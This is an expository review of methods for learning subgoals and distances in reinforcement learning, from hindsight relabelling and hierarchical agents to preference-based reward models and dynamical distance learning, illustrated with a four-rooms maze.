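# Learning subgoals from occasional human comparisons of agent behaviour in reinforcement learning

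## Background: distant goals, sparse rewards and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This works well when rewards are frequent, but many useful tasks give no reward until the end. For example, a robot stacking blocks may be rewarded only when the stack is complete. On long tasks of this kind, the agent needs subgoals chosen by a person or an algorithm. Subgoals are intermediate states to reach on the way to the final goal.

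People can help choose subgoals with fairly little effort. Demonstrating a task takes skill, and listing subgoals takes detailed knowledge of the environment, but almost anyone can compare two snapshots of an agent's behaviour and pick the one that is further along. Each such choice is called a comparison label. Since 2017, researchers have combined these labels with a measure of distance or progress that the agent learns from its own experience, which takes no human time. It is hard to tell from the published results how far a few human choices can steer an agent this way, because many of the results also depend on labels produced by a program, recorded demonstrations, or what the agent learned unaided.

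### A maze with four rooms

A small maze from *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) shows the difficulty. The maze is a square floor with four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right room, and the goal is in the top right room. No door connects these two rooms, so the agent must go left, up and then right, through both of the other rooms. The state is just the agent's position (x, y), and there are nine actions: a step in one of eight directions, or no move.

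A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is called sparse. An untrained agent wanders at random and will hardly ever pass three doorways in the right order within one attempt, so almost every attempt earns 0. Learning algorithms improve a policy by comparing the total rewards that follow different actions. When all the totals are 0, they have no basis for preferring one action over another. Torne and colleagues trained an agent on this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and after training the agent still ended 1.45 units away, on average over four runs.

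The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for getting nearer, which raises the question of what "near" means. Neighbouring room centres in this maze lie about 0.5 units apart. If the doorways line up with the centres, the distances to the centre of the goal room come out like this:

| Room | Straight line | Along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom right (start) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Bottom left | 0.71 | 1.00 |
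| Top left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top right (goal) | 0 | 0 |

The first necessary move increases the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, and after two of the three moves that distance is no shorter than at the start. An agent guided by it pushes against the wall. Torne and colleagues give a distance of 1.6 units for the start, which fits the right-hand column, so their distance evidently follows the corridors. When they rewarded PPO according to that distance, it ended 0.05 units from the goal. A good distance measure would therefore nearly solve the maze by itself, but writing one requires already knowing the maze's layout.

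Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the route distance an exact form. Their shortest transition distance is the expected number of steps to the first arrival at a state, under the best possible policy:

$$d_{\text{st}}(s_1,s_2)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[T_{s_1s_2}\mid\pi\right]$$

Here $T_{s_1s_2}$ is the time of first arrival at $s_2$ from $s_1$. The distance can differ with direction, as with a one-way door. Zhang and colleagues add that computing it accurately is often as hard as learning the optimal goal-reaching policy, so using it to learn that policy is somewhat circular. Practical methods use weaker measures, such as a dynamical distance, which is the expected number of steps a particular policy takes to get from one state to the other, given that it gets there.

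### Learning from the goals an agent did reach

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as input and returns an action. The reward also depends on the goal and equals 1 when the state matches it. One network then covers many tasks, and practice on easy goals may help with hard ones.

It also allows hindsight relabelling, now a standard technique. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain it with ice hockey in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their agent therefore stores each step with the original goal, and again with a goal it reached later in the attempt, recomputing the reward to match. Swapping goals is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them.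 The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy would not have taken.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy task, in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a string of bits matches a target. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With relabelling, it solved strings of 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ states. They then had a simulated robot arm push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The algorithm solved none of these three tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The one human contribution was a recorded state for the picking task, in which the gripper already held the box. Half of the training attempts started from that state. The team later found it unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table.

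The proportion of relabelled data affects how well the agent learns. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by replaying each step with four or eight goals from later in the same attempt, and results got worse beyond eight. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, 2025) reports a similar pattern for AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans by searching a tree of moves. The agent struggled when it had too few relabelled samples, but it forgot earlier experience and became unstable when it had too many.

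In the robot-arm experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with several functions of the straight-line distance between object and target. Every function failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push brought a lower reward than not pushing.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, extended relabelling by removing the reward. Any trajectory, however poor, is a successful demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended, so their agent imitates its own trajectories under the relabelled goals. Every pair of moments in a trajectory supplies a training example, so an attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225. They credit the underlying idea to Kaelbling in 1993. The agent learns nothing from missing its original goal, and *Autonomous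 Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds negative feedback to try to address this.

Exploration is the more serious limit in the maze. Relabelling teaches an agent about places it has visited, and the network has to generalise from those to everywhere else. Ghosh and colleagues identify this as the weakness of their method, which relies on randomness in the policy to find new places. Torne and colleagues tested the method on a floor of nine rooms, and it failed. The agent had practised on goals in the rooms it could reach, and when a goal was on the far side of a wall, it walked into the wall. In the four rooms maze, the agent ended an average of 1.15 units from the goal, with wide variation between runs.

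### Two-level agents and their two troubles

Another response to distance is to divide the work. In a two-level agent, the high-level policy proposes a subgoal every so many steps and the low-level policy takes the actions to reach it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a widely used version, HIRO. Every $c$ steps its high-level policy outputs a desired change in the state, $g_t$. The low-level policy receives a reward at each step equal to minus the remaining distance,

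$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert_2,$$

while the high-level policy collects whatever the environment pays over those $c$ steps. The low-level policy thus has something to learn from at once, even if the environment pays nothing, and the high-level policy has far fewer decisions to make. The straight line is back in this formula, but over a short hop it has less room to mislead.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot in a ⊃-shaped corridor, which poses much the same problem as the four rooms. With HIRO, the robot reached the far end in 99% of trials, while a single-level policy made almost no progress. The robot received reward for approaching the target, so the experiment did not test learning from sparse rewards.

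One problem with this design is that the high-level policy may propose subgoals that the low-level policy cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that the high-level policy chooses from the whole goal space, which is often as large as the state space, so both levels waste training on unreachable subgoals. In the maze, for example, if the high-level policy picks the goal room as its first subgoal, the low-level policy runs into the wall. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow only subgoals within $k$ steps of the current state, measured by the shortest transition distance. They prove that an optimal policy is still possible under this restriction if the environment is deterministic and every state is reachable from every other.

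A learned distance can itself cause bad subgoal proposals. Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, looked for subgoals halfway between state and goal, measuring distance by the agent's own estimate of the steps required. They warn that an unrestricted search can settle on infeasible robot poses or unrealistic images that happen to have low estimated distances both from the state and to the goal. To prevent this, they kept the proposals close to states the agent had visited. Here, a subgoal is reachable if the current policy can get to it from the present state, so reachability changes as the policy improves.

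That change causes the other problem. Early in training, the high-level policy may propose "two units to the left" and the robot falls over. After more training, the robot can walk two units to the left, but the memory still contains the old outcome, and the high-level policy keeps learning from it. HIRO corrects this by replacing the stored subgoal with one that would make the current low-level policy likely to take the original actions. It tries ten candidates (the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change) and stores the one that makes those actions most likely. A simpler method, hierarchical actor-critic, replaces the proposed subgoal with the state actually achieved. As Murphy explains in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each level can then train as if the level below were already perfect.

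Nachum and colleagues found that, without its correction, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks and clearly worse on the two where the robot had to move a block. They also tried training the low-level policy first and then freezing it, which removes the problem altogether. This lowered performance on the harder navigation tasks because later stretches of the route required new movements.

Neither remedy helps the high-level policy identify which reachable subgoals lie in the right direction. In the start room of the maze, the doorway on the left and the wall at the top look equally good to the policy until the agent receives a reward from the environment.

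### Fitting a reward to human choices

A person looking at the floor plan knows better, and a comparison is a cheap way to pass that knowledge on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a modern agent on such answers. Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on a predicted reward.
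2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declares that they cannot compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns scores that account for the answers so far. These scores are the predicted reward in the first process.

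The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If clips A and B have total scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance of preferring A is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx7.39/10.11\approx0.73$. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this chance, because the difference is still 1, so both sets of scores fit any comparisons equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. They also assume that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the influence of a single mistaken answer.

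In this model, the gap between two scores measures how reliably people prefer one item to the other. Scores of 4 and 2, for example, give a 0.88 chance that people prefer the higher-scored item. The score gap has little to do with time. Suppose people compare a state 5 steps from the goal with one 20 steps away, and then with one 200 steps away. If they pick the nearer state every time, the two sets of answers look identical, although the second gap in steps is thirteen times as wide. Comparisons therefore show the order of states but not how many time steps separate them. A distance learned from the agent's own experience has the opposite strength and weakness, which is the main reason for combining the two.

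Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and their agents performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. For each of seven Atari games they used 5,500 labels, with more mixed results; in Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 labels in less than an hour.

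The same experiments were also run with scripted labels, which a program generated from the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer the robot upright. Each human result came from a single run and was compared with an average of several scripted runs. The authors did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks and all of the novel behaviours. The results are therefore good evidence that people can provide useful labels, but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

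All the tests of what made the system work also used scripted labels, and two of them bear on later methods. Comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of labels. Collecting all the labels at the start, before the agent had learned anything, led to odd behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. As an agent improves, it reaches states that nobody has judged yet, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them.

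### Adding a score without changing the best policy

In this system the learned score replaces the reward, so mistakes in the labels go straight into what the policy pursues. A gentler use is to keep the task's own reward and add the score as guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, a potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

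$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to reward one step later. The best policy for the new reward is then also the best policy for the old one. With $\gamma$ below 1 this holds for any bounded $\Phi$. With $\gamma=1$ the task must end in an absorbing state, one the agent never leaves. The reason is that the additions cancel along a trajectory. Each state's potential comes in with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and if $\Phi$ is 0 at the end, all that remains is $-\Phi$ of the starting state, the same for every policy.

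Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score best. In the maze, suppose the agent receives 0.5 whenever it enters a room nearer to the goal and loses nothing when it goes back. It can then collect reward forever by moving back and forth through one doorway. With a potential, the agent loses reward on the return trip, so the loop gains it nothing.

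The theorem holds for any potential, so a score learned from comparisons can serve as one, even though its additive constant and scale are arbitrary. But the theorem only covers which policy is best, and a bad potential can still make that policy harder to find. For example, with the straight-line distance as $\Phi$, the agent is penalised for leaving the start room by the correct door. The theorem also assumes that $\Phi$ is fixed, whereas a learned score changes throughout training.

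### How much a label can carry

A choice between two items conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among five conveys at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits. An answer conveys the maximum only if all the options were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If people pick the better of two items only 73% of the time, as with scores of 2 and 1, each answer conveys about 0.16 bits about which item is better, so it takes at least six such answers to get one bit.

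By this measure, the 700 labels behind each of the 2017 robotics results come to less than 90 bytes, or less than 140 if "equal" counts as a third answer. That is too little to specify a walking gait, so nearly everything in the finished policy must have come from the agent's own practice, with the labels selecting among behaviours that practice had produced. A few bits can still be very useful if they arrive at the right point. Three error-free comparisons are enough to rank the other three rooms of the maze by their distance from the goal room. If a method needs hundreds, the extra comparisons are mistaken, repetitive, or used to teach a network what a room is.

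The most information a comparison can provide is the same whatever the person compares, but the answer's usefulness depends on what is compared. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips. Torne and colleagues used comparisons of single states to train a goal selector, which picks the visited states that an agent should return to. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts comparisons of either states or whole trajectories, on the grounds that a single frame is easier to judge than a video. This seems at odds with the poor results for single frames in 2017, but the tasks may explain the difference, because a still picture reveals much more about how close a robot is to a doorway than about how well it runs. Other methods ask for comparisons of end states, proposed subgoals or entire sequences of subgoals. Because these kinds of labels are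 not interchangeable, a label count means little unless we know what was compared.

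## A learned time-to-reach distance, with a person choosing the goal (2019)

In the four rooms maze, an agent came close to solving the task when its reward was based on distance along the corridors, but calculating that distance required a floor plan. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) had the agent estimate distances in time steps from its own trajectories. A person only had to pick a goal from a handful of recent outcomes. With ten such choices, a real robot hand learned to turn a valve.

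### The training loop

The dynamical distance from state $s$ to state $s'$ under a policy $\pi$ is the average number of steps between them, over trajectories that visit both in that order:

$$d^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,j-i \;\middle|\; s_i=s,\ s_j=s',\ j\ge i\,\right]$$

The general definition lets each step have its own cost, such as energy used, but in the experiments every step counted as 1. Training repeats four stages:

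1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode and stores the trajectory.
2. A neural network $d_\psi$ learns to predict the number of steps between two states of the same trajectory.
3. From time to time, a person looks at the final states of a few recent episodes and picks the one closest to the desired result. That state becomes the goal $g$.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the policy to keep the predicted distance to $g$ small.

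The distance network learns by ordinary regression. It receives two states from times $i\le j$, chosen at random, and its target is the gap between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_d(\psi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(d_\psi(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\right)^2\right]$$

An episode of 200 steps contains 20,100 pairs of different moments, and the step counter supplies the target for each of them. The policy then receives a reward of $-d_\psi(s_t,g)$ at every step, so it minimises

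$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, d_\psi(s_t,g)\right].$$

Unlike a sparse reward, this one changes as the agent moves, so even a failed attempt contains information about which actions helped.

Practising how to reach a state it has already visited lets the agent explore further from there. The agent takes random actions for the last tenth of each episode, so once it has learned to reach the goal quickly, this exploration begins near the goal instead of at the start. The person sees where the random actions ended, and with luck one of the outcomes is a little further along. Picking it moves the goal forward, the agent learns to get there quickly, and the next random actions start from the new place. In the four rooms maze, a person might first pick an end state near the left doorway, then one beyond it, and so on around the corner. Each choice is a subgoal, and the person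 doesn't have to plan the sequence in advance.

Hartikainen and colleagues tested the learned distance in an S-shaped maze. The estimates accounted for the walls and closely matched the true distances. Training episodes in that test started from random points throughout the maze, so the agent had no exploration problem to solve.

### A distance that ignores failed attempts

The definition averages only over trajectories that reach the goal, which can make a dangerous route look short. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this problem using two routes to a goal. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps. The risky route takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise, the agent gets stuck in a dead end. The safe route takes three steps and always succeeds.

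Attempts that reach the goal by the risky route always take two steps, so the route's distance would still be 2 if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded. An agent that greedily chooses the action with the shortest distance to the goal therefore takes the risky route every time.

This is why the method uses the distance as a reward and adds it up over the episode. An agent in the dead end keeps paying for its distance from the goal until the episode ends. If $D$ is the distance that the network assigns to the dead end, and there is no discounting, the expected costs are:

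| Route | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | 1 | 0.1D | 0.7D | 3 + 0.8D |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The safe route wins if $D$ is greater than 3.75. This calculation scores each route with the distances of a policy that always takes it. In actual training, one network evaluates both routes, so they share the same value for the start state. That value cancels out of the comparison, which lowers the threshold to 2.5.

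Either way, the result depends on $D$, which the training data doesn't determine. The regression trains on a pair of states only if one trajectory visits both in order, and no trajectory leads from the dead end to the goal, so the network has to extrapolate from other states. If the dead end looks like a state just before the goal, the network might estimate $D$ as close to 1, and the agent would keep taking the risk.

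Hartikainen and colleagues argue in an appendix that the summed objective leads to the safe route. Their derivation counts the remaining steps over all continuations, including those that never reach the goal. If each step in the example's dead end counts as a step short of the goal, the count is 8.2 for the risky route and still 6 for the safe one. Their conclusion is right for this count, but the regression learns a different quantity.

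They also prove a result for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. If the agent alternates between learning the distance for its current policy and finding the best policy for that distance, no route gets longer from one round to the next, and the process can only settle on the shortest routes. All of their simulated tasks were deterministic, so none had risky routes of this kind. Summing still worked much better than acting greedily, and they write that they do not fully understand why.

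### Ten choices for a real robot hand

In the main experiment, a robot hand with nine degrees of freedom had to rotate a valve by 180 degrees. Its input was a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Every 10,000 steps during the first four hours of training, an operator looked at the final images of the ten latest episodes, alongside the previous goal, and typed the number of the best one. After ten choices, the operator stopped giving input, and the hand practised for another four hours.

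Hartikainen and colleagues compared the result with soft actor-critic using a hand-designed reward based on the true state, and with VICE, which learns a reward from example images of the finished task. VICE needed 20 images, and somebody had to set the valve to the right position to take them. All three methods brought the valve about equally close to the target angle.

A choice among eleven images conveys at most $\log_2 11\approx3.5$ bits, so the operator supplied no more than 35 bits in total, and the hand learned how to move its fingers entirely from practice. An episode lasted 200 steps, so the hand made about 50 attempts between questions, and the operator saw the last ten.

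The last image the person chose must have shown the valve close to its target, because the hand solved the task while pursuing that image. It served the same purpose as one of VICE's examples, except that the robot had produced the scene itself. The earlier choices supplied the subgoals along the way. How much those subgoals mattered is unclear, because the paper reports no valve experiment in which the agent received the final image at the start, or in which a program picked goals at random.

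### Simulated robots with scripted choices

In the simulated tasks, a program chose the goals instead of a person, comparing the final states of the last five episodes and picking the one in which the robot had moved furthest in the desired direction. Hartikainen and colleagues used 100 such choices for each of three walking or running robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant). A pole-balancing task needed only one, because its goal is the state it starts in. They compared their method with the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, which received 750 comparisons of clips per task.

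The distance method learned faster and ended with higher scores on every task except Hopper. The Ant run was unfinished when the paper was submitted, so HalfCheetah is the only completed locomotion task on which 100 choices produced better results than 750 comparisons.

Even in that comparison, the two methods differed in several ways. A choice among five can carry more information than a choice between two, so the labels carried at most 232 bits for the newer method and 750 for the older one. That is a ratio of about three, compared with seven and a half for the label counts. The older method also used a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs more experience than soft actor-critic, as Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge. Their own method is designed for reaching states, and running has no final state, so they set the goal as getting as far as possible within the episode. The experiment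 shows that a few choices can direct a runner, but not how many labels the learned distance itself saved.

Another variant removed the person. The agent chose as its goal the recently visited state with the greatest estimated distance from the start. It learned to run and to balance the pole without any labels, but the robots ran in different directions in separate training runs, so a person's choices were needed to set the direction.

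### Which parts the method needs

Hartikainen and colleagues used a simulated version of the valve to test three changes to the method:

| Change | From low-dimensional state | From images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | Learned |
| Minimise the distance greedily, without summing | Failed | Failed |
| Learn the distance by temporal-difference updates | Failed | Failed |
| Replace the distance with −1 per step, plus hindsight relabelling | Learned | Failed |

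Temporal-difference updates set the estimated distance from a state to the goal to one step plus the estimate from the next state. In principle, this can give distances between states that no single trajectory connects, but an error in one estimate spreads to every estimate that depends on it. Regression on the recorded number of steps between states avoids this spread of errors because its targets are measurements.

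Hindsight relabelling was the strongest alternative. It succeeded from low-dimensional states using the same chosen goals, which suggests that those goals can work without a learned distance when the state description is compact. With images, the agent has to recognise whether it has reached a goal made of 3,072 numbers, almost all of them irrelevant. Earlier applications of hindsight relabelling usually avoided this problem by describing a goal with a few coordinates, such as an object's position. The learned distance was therefore most useful where nobody had supplied such a description.

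### Four limits of the original distance

The distance is specific to the current policy, so the network that estimates it has to be trained on recent trajectories. Step counts from an older, less capable policy would be too high. Hartikainen and colleagues trained the network on the latest 10,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task. They could still train the policy on older data, but the need for recent trajectories ruled out training the distance network in advance on existing recordings.

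The end of an episode biases the distance estimate downward, slightly for nearby states and more for distant ones. Suppose the agent is at step 150 of 200 and will reach some state in either 20 steps or 100, with equal probability. The true average is 60, but the episode ends before any of the slower arrivals, so every recorded gap is 20. The regression also counts later visits to a state, not just the first, so an agent that reaches a state and stays there raises the estimate of how long it takes to get there.

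The estimates may violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C never takes longer than going from A to B and then to C. If one trajectory goes from the start of a maze to a doorway in 20 steps, and another goes from the doorway to the goal in 30, the goal is at most 50 steps from the start. But if no single trajectory runs from the start to the goal, the network has no training target for that distance and can predict any value.

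Another limit is that all exploration happens around the state the person picked most recently, so a careless pick would have sent the valve-turning hand toward the wrong place for about 50 episodes. The person also sees only final states, so they can't pick a promising state from the middle of an episode. The ten choices contain some information about what the person wants in general, but the agent never fits a model to them.

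### Keeping up with a changing policy

The other learned distances of that time had similar problems. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues defined the distance between two states as half the average round-trip time. This distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a one-way door. They also estimated it from trajectories that contained both states, which excludes failures to get from one to the other.

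Venkattaramanujam and colleagues' agent counted a goal as reached when the learned distance fell below a threshold. The distances changed as the policy changed, so the region that counted as "reached" could expand around the goal. To prevent this, they proposed having the agent act at random for a while at the end of each episode and training the network only on those steps. The random policy doesn't change during training, so its distances remain stable. However, they measure how long random wandering takes to reach a goal, which can be very different from how long a competent agent takes.

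Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, kept the original distance and accepted its drift. They trained it on the latest 100,000 steps of a million-step memory, and sorted distances into bins that were narrow for short distances and wide for long ones. The agent then practised on goals from the furthest bins. Early in training these goals were close to the start, because the agent had not been anywhere else, and they moved outwards as it improved. On four simulated tasks, the agent learned faster than with random goals and mostly reached the same final level. A program can therefore set the difficulty of goals without human labels if the final task is to reach any goal rather than one in particular.

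By 2026, some methods used the mismatch between old estimates and new behaviour as a signal. *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) describes an agent by Kobanda and colleagues that plans over a graph of landmarks and corrects the graph whenever a journey takes longer or shorter than predicted.

### Distances that count failures

The flaw in the risky-route example has a fairly clean solution. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, replaced the expected travel time with a probability. Imagine stopping the agent at a random moment, where after every step it continues with probability $\gamma$. Let $p(g\mid s)$ be the chance that it is at $g$ when it stops, having started from $s$. Their successor distance is

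$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=\min_\pi\,\log\frac{p^\pi(g\mid g)}{p^\pi(g\mid s)}.$$

Failed attempts lower the probability in the denominator and so increase the distance. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, then $p(g\mid g)=1$, and the two routes from the example have $p(g\mid s)=0.9\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. With $\gamma=0.99$, these are 0.882 and 0.970. Dividing the distances by $-\log\gamma$ converts them back into steps, which makes the risky route 12.5 steps long and the safe one 3. The designer doesn't have to choose a separate value for the dead end. Which route is shorter still depends on how much the designer cares about delay. If $\gamma$ is below 0.9, one extra step reduces $p(g\mid s)$ more than a 10% chance of failure does, so the risky route is shorter.

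Myers and colleagues estimate these probabilities with contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given state from states drawn at random. They also prove that the successor distance obeys the triangle inequality even in environments with randomness, where ordinary travel times can violate it.

In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) kept a distance measured in time and accounted separately for the failures it leaves out. In their example, two actions both reach a goal in 200 steps when they succeed, but the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 10%. A network trained on arrivals gives both the same distance, even though the expected waiting time, discounted and cut off after 1,000 steps, is 226 steps for the first and 587 for the second.

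Their remedy has two parts. First, when an agent fails to reach a goal within 1,000 steps, training pushes the learned distance to that goal up to at least 1,000. In the earlier example, this would supply the missing lower limit on $D$, far above 3.75. Second, the policy follows a prediction of when the agent will arrive and how long it will stay, while the distance only shapes the network's internal representation. In four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained this way reached the goal in 98% or 99% of episodes, compared with 34% to 92% for earlier methods. In the hardest maze, the learned distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the robot needed.

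The policy learned nothing when Bohlinger and Peters made it follow the distance directly. The greedy version had also failed in 2019. An accurate distance does not seem to produce a good policy unless something else accounts for reliability.

The distances still describe what the agent can do now rather than the shortest possible route, and the network still cannot measure journeys longer than the 1,000-step window. The method also failed on tasks with a robot arm. The goal was the position of an object that the arm rarely moved, so the trajectories contained few examples of progress.

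### Joining separate trajectories

Enforcing the triangle inequality allows an agent to combine journeys that it has never made in one go. A distance that obeys it but may differ with direction is a quasimetric. As *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains, Wang and colleagues observed in 2023 that the shortest travel time in a deterministic environment is always a quasimetric. One can therefore restrict the network to such functions without excluding the right answer. A common way to do so, with learned functions $u$ and $v$ of the state, is

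$$d(x,y)=\max_k\,\bigl[u_k(x)-u_k(y)\bigr]_+ +\lVert v(x)-v(y)\rVert_2,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The second term is an ordinary distance, equal in both directions. The first can be large one way and zero the other, as with climbing a hill and sliding down it. Both obey the triangle inequality, so their sum does too, whatever the network learns. In the example with the doorway, a network that has correctly learned the distances of 20 and 30 cannot put the goal more than 50 steps from the start.

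Myers and colleagues tested this on a small navigation task. They recorded four kinds of trajectory, then asked the agent to make journeys that required parts of several. It reached about 80% of the goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. They also trained the agent to control a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, using two different sets of recordings. It succeeded in 68% of attempts with one set and 75% with the other, compared with 53% and 52% for the 2023 quasimetric method. With these distances, the agents needed no data beyond the fixed recordings.

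The recordings still affected the result, because contrastive learning measures the behaviour that produced the data. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, added two conditions to get from there to the best possible behaviour. One is that choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a state then cannot be greater than the distance after its best action. The other is that the distance after an action must agree with an average over everything that could happen next, good and bad:

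$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{-d(s',g)}\right].$$

Together, these conditions let the agent choose its actions but not their random outcomes. Myers and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal distance from poor data in a random environment, as long as the data cover every state and action. That requirement is hard to meet for an agent that has not yet found the goal. The method makes better use of experience but does not help collect it.

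Estimating long distances from images has also become more practical. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded gaps of up to eight steps directly, as in 2019. For longer gaps, the training target is eight steps plus the network's own estimate of the rest. This is a form of the temporal-difference learning that had failed on the valve, but the measured short gaps keep the scale of the estimates from drifting, and the estimates can extend beyond the end of an episode. Adding the learned distance to a policy that imitated recordings raised its success rate from 68% to 100% on one arm-reaching task and by five to nine percentage points on three others.

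The results were uneven, though. On a visual maze, the full method succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with 29% for plain imitation. Yuan and colleagues also weight training towards lower estimates to find shorter routes. In a random environment, this favours lucky outcomes, so it could bring back a version of the risky-route problem.

*Time-to-Goal* (2026) trains its network on the order of states in a trajectory instead of the number of steps between them. Given three states, the network only has to place the later state further from the starting one than the earlier state is. The order in time in effect supplies comparison labels, which, like human comparisons, rank the states without giving the size of the gaps. The resulting distance obeys the triangle inequality but is the same in both directions.

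### Whether better goal descriptions improve control

The original method used the whole image as the goal, so a change in lighting changes the network's input even if the valve has not moved. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by its distances from all other states. In the four rooms maze, the goal room would be described by the route distances from each room: 1.50, 1.00, 0.50 and 0. Two images of the same situation get the same list because they take equally long to reach from any state. Park and colleagues prove that such a list contains enough information to choose the best actions and leaves out noise. A real state space has too many states to list, so they learn a short vector that approximates the list. They report consistent improvements across 20 navigation and manipulation tasks.

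Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether the accuracy of the distances was responsible. They used simulated mazes, where exact distances can be computed, and gave the agent these instead of the learned ones. Six of nine comparisons showed no detectable difference. The exact distances did better in two and worse in one.

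They then deliberately made the description worse. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, success was 32% with learned distances, 30% with exact distances and 32% with random numbers that only identified the goal. Adding sine and cosine functions of the agent's own coordinates to its observations, which makes neighbouring places easier for a network to distinguish, had a far greater effect, raising success from 32% to 84%.

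This is good evidence that these agents used the description as little more than a name for the goal. It has limited relevance to dynamical distance learning, where the distance is the reward, so random numbers would give the agent nothing to follow. Sakib and colleagues also worked only with fixed recordings and known coordinates, and the benefit of their position features did not carry over to manipulation tasks. But their results mean that a more accurate distance does not guarantee better control, and that crediting a gain to a more accurate distance requires a control experiment with a deliberately bad one.

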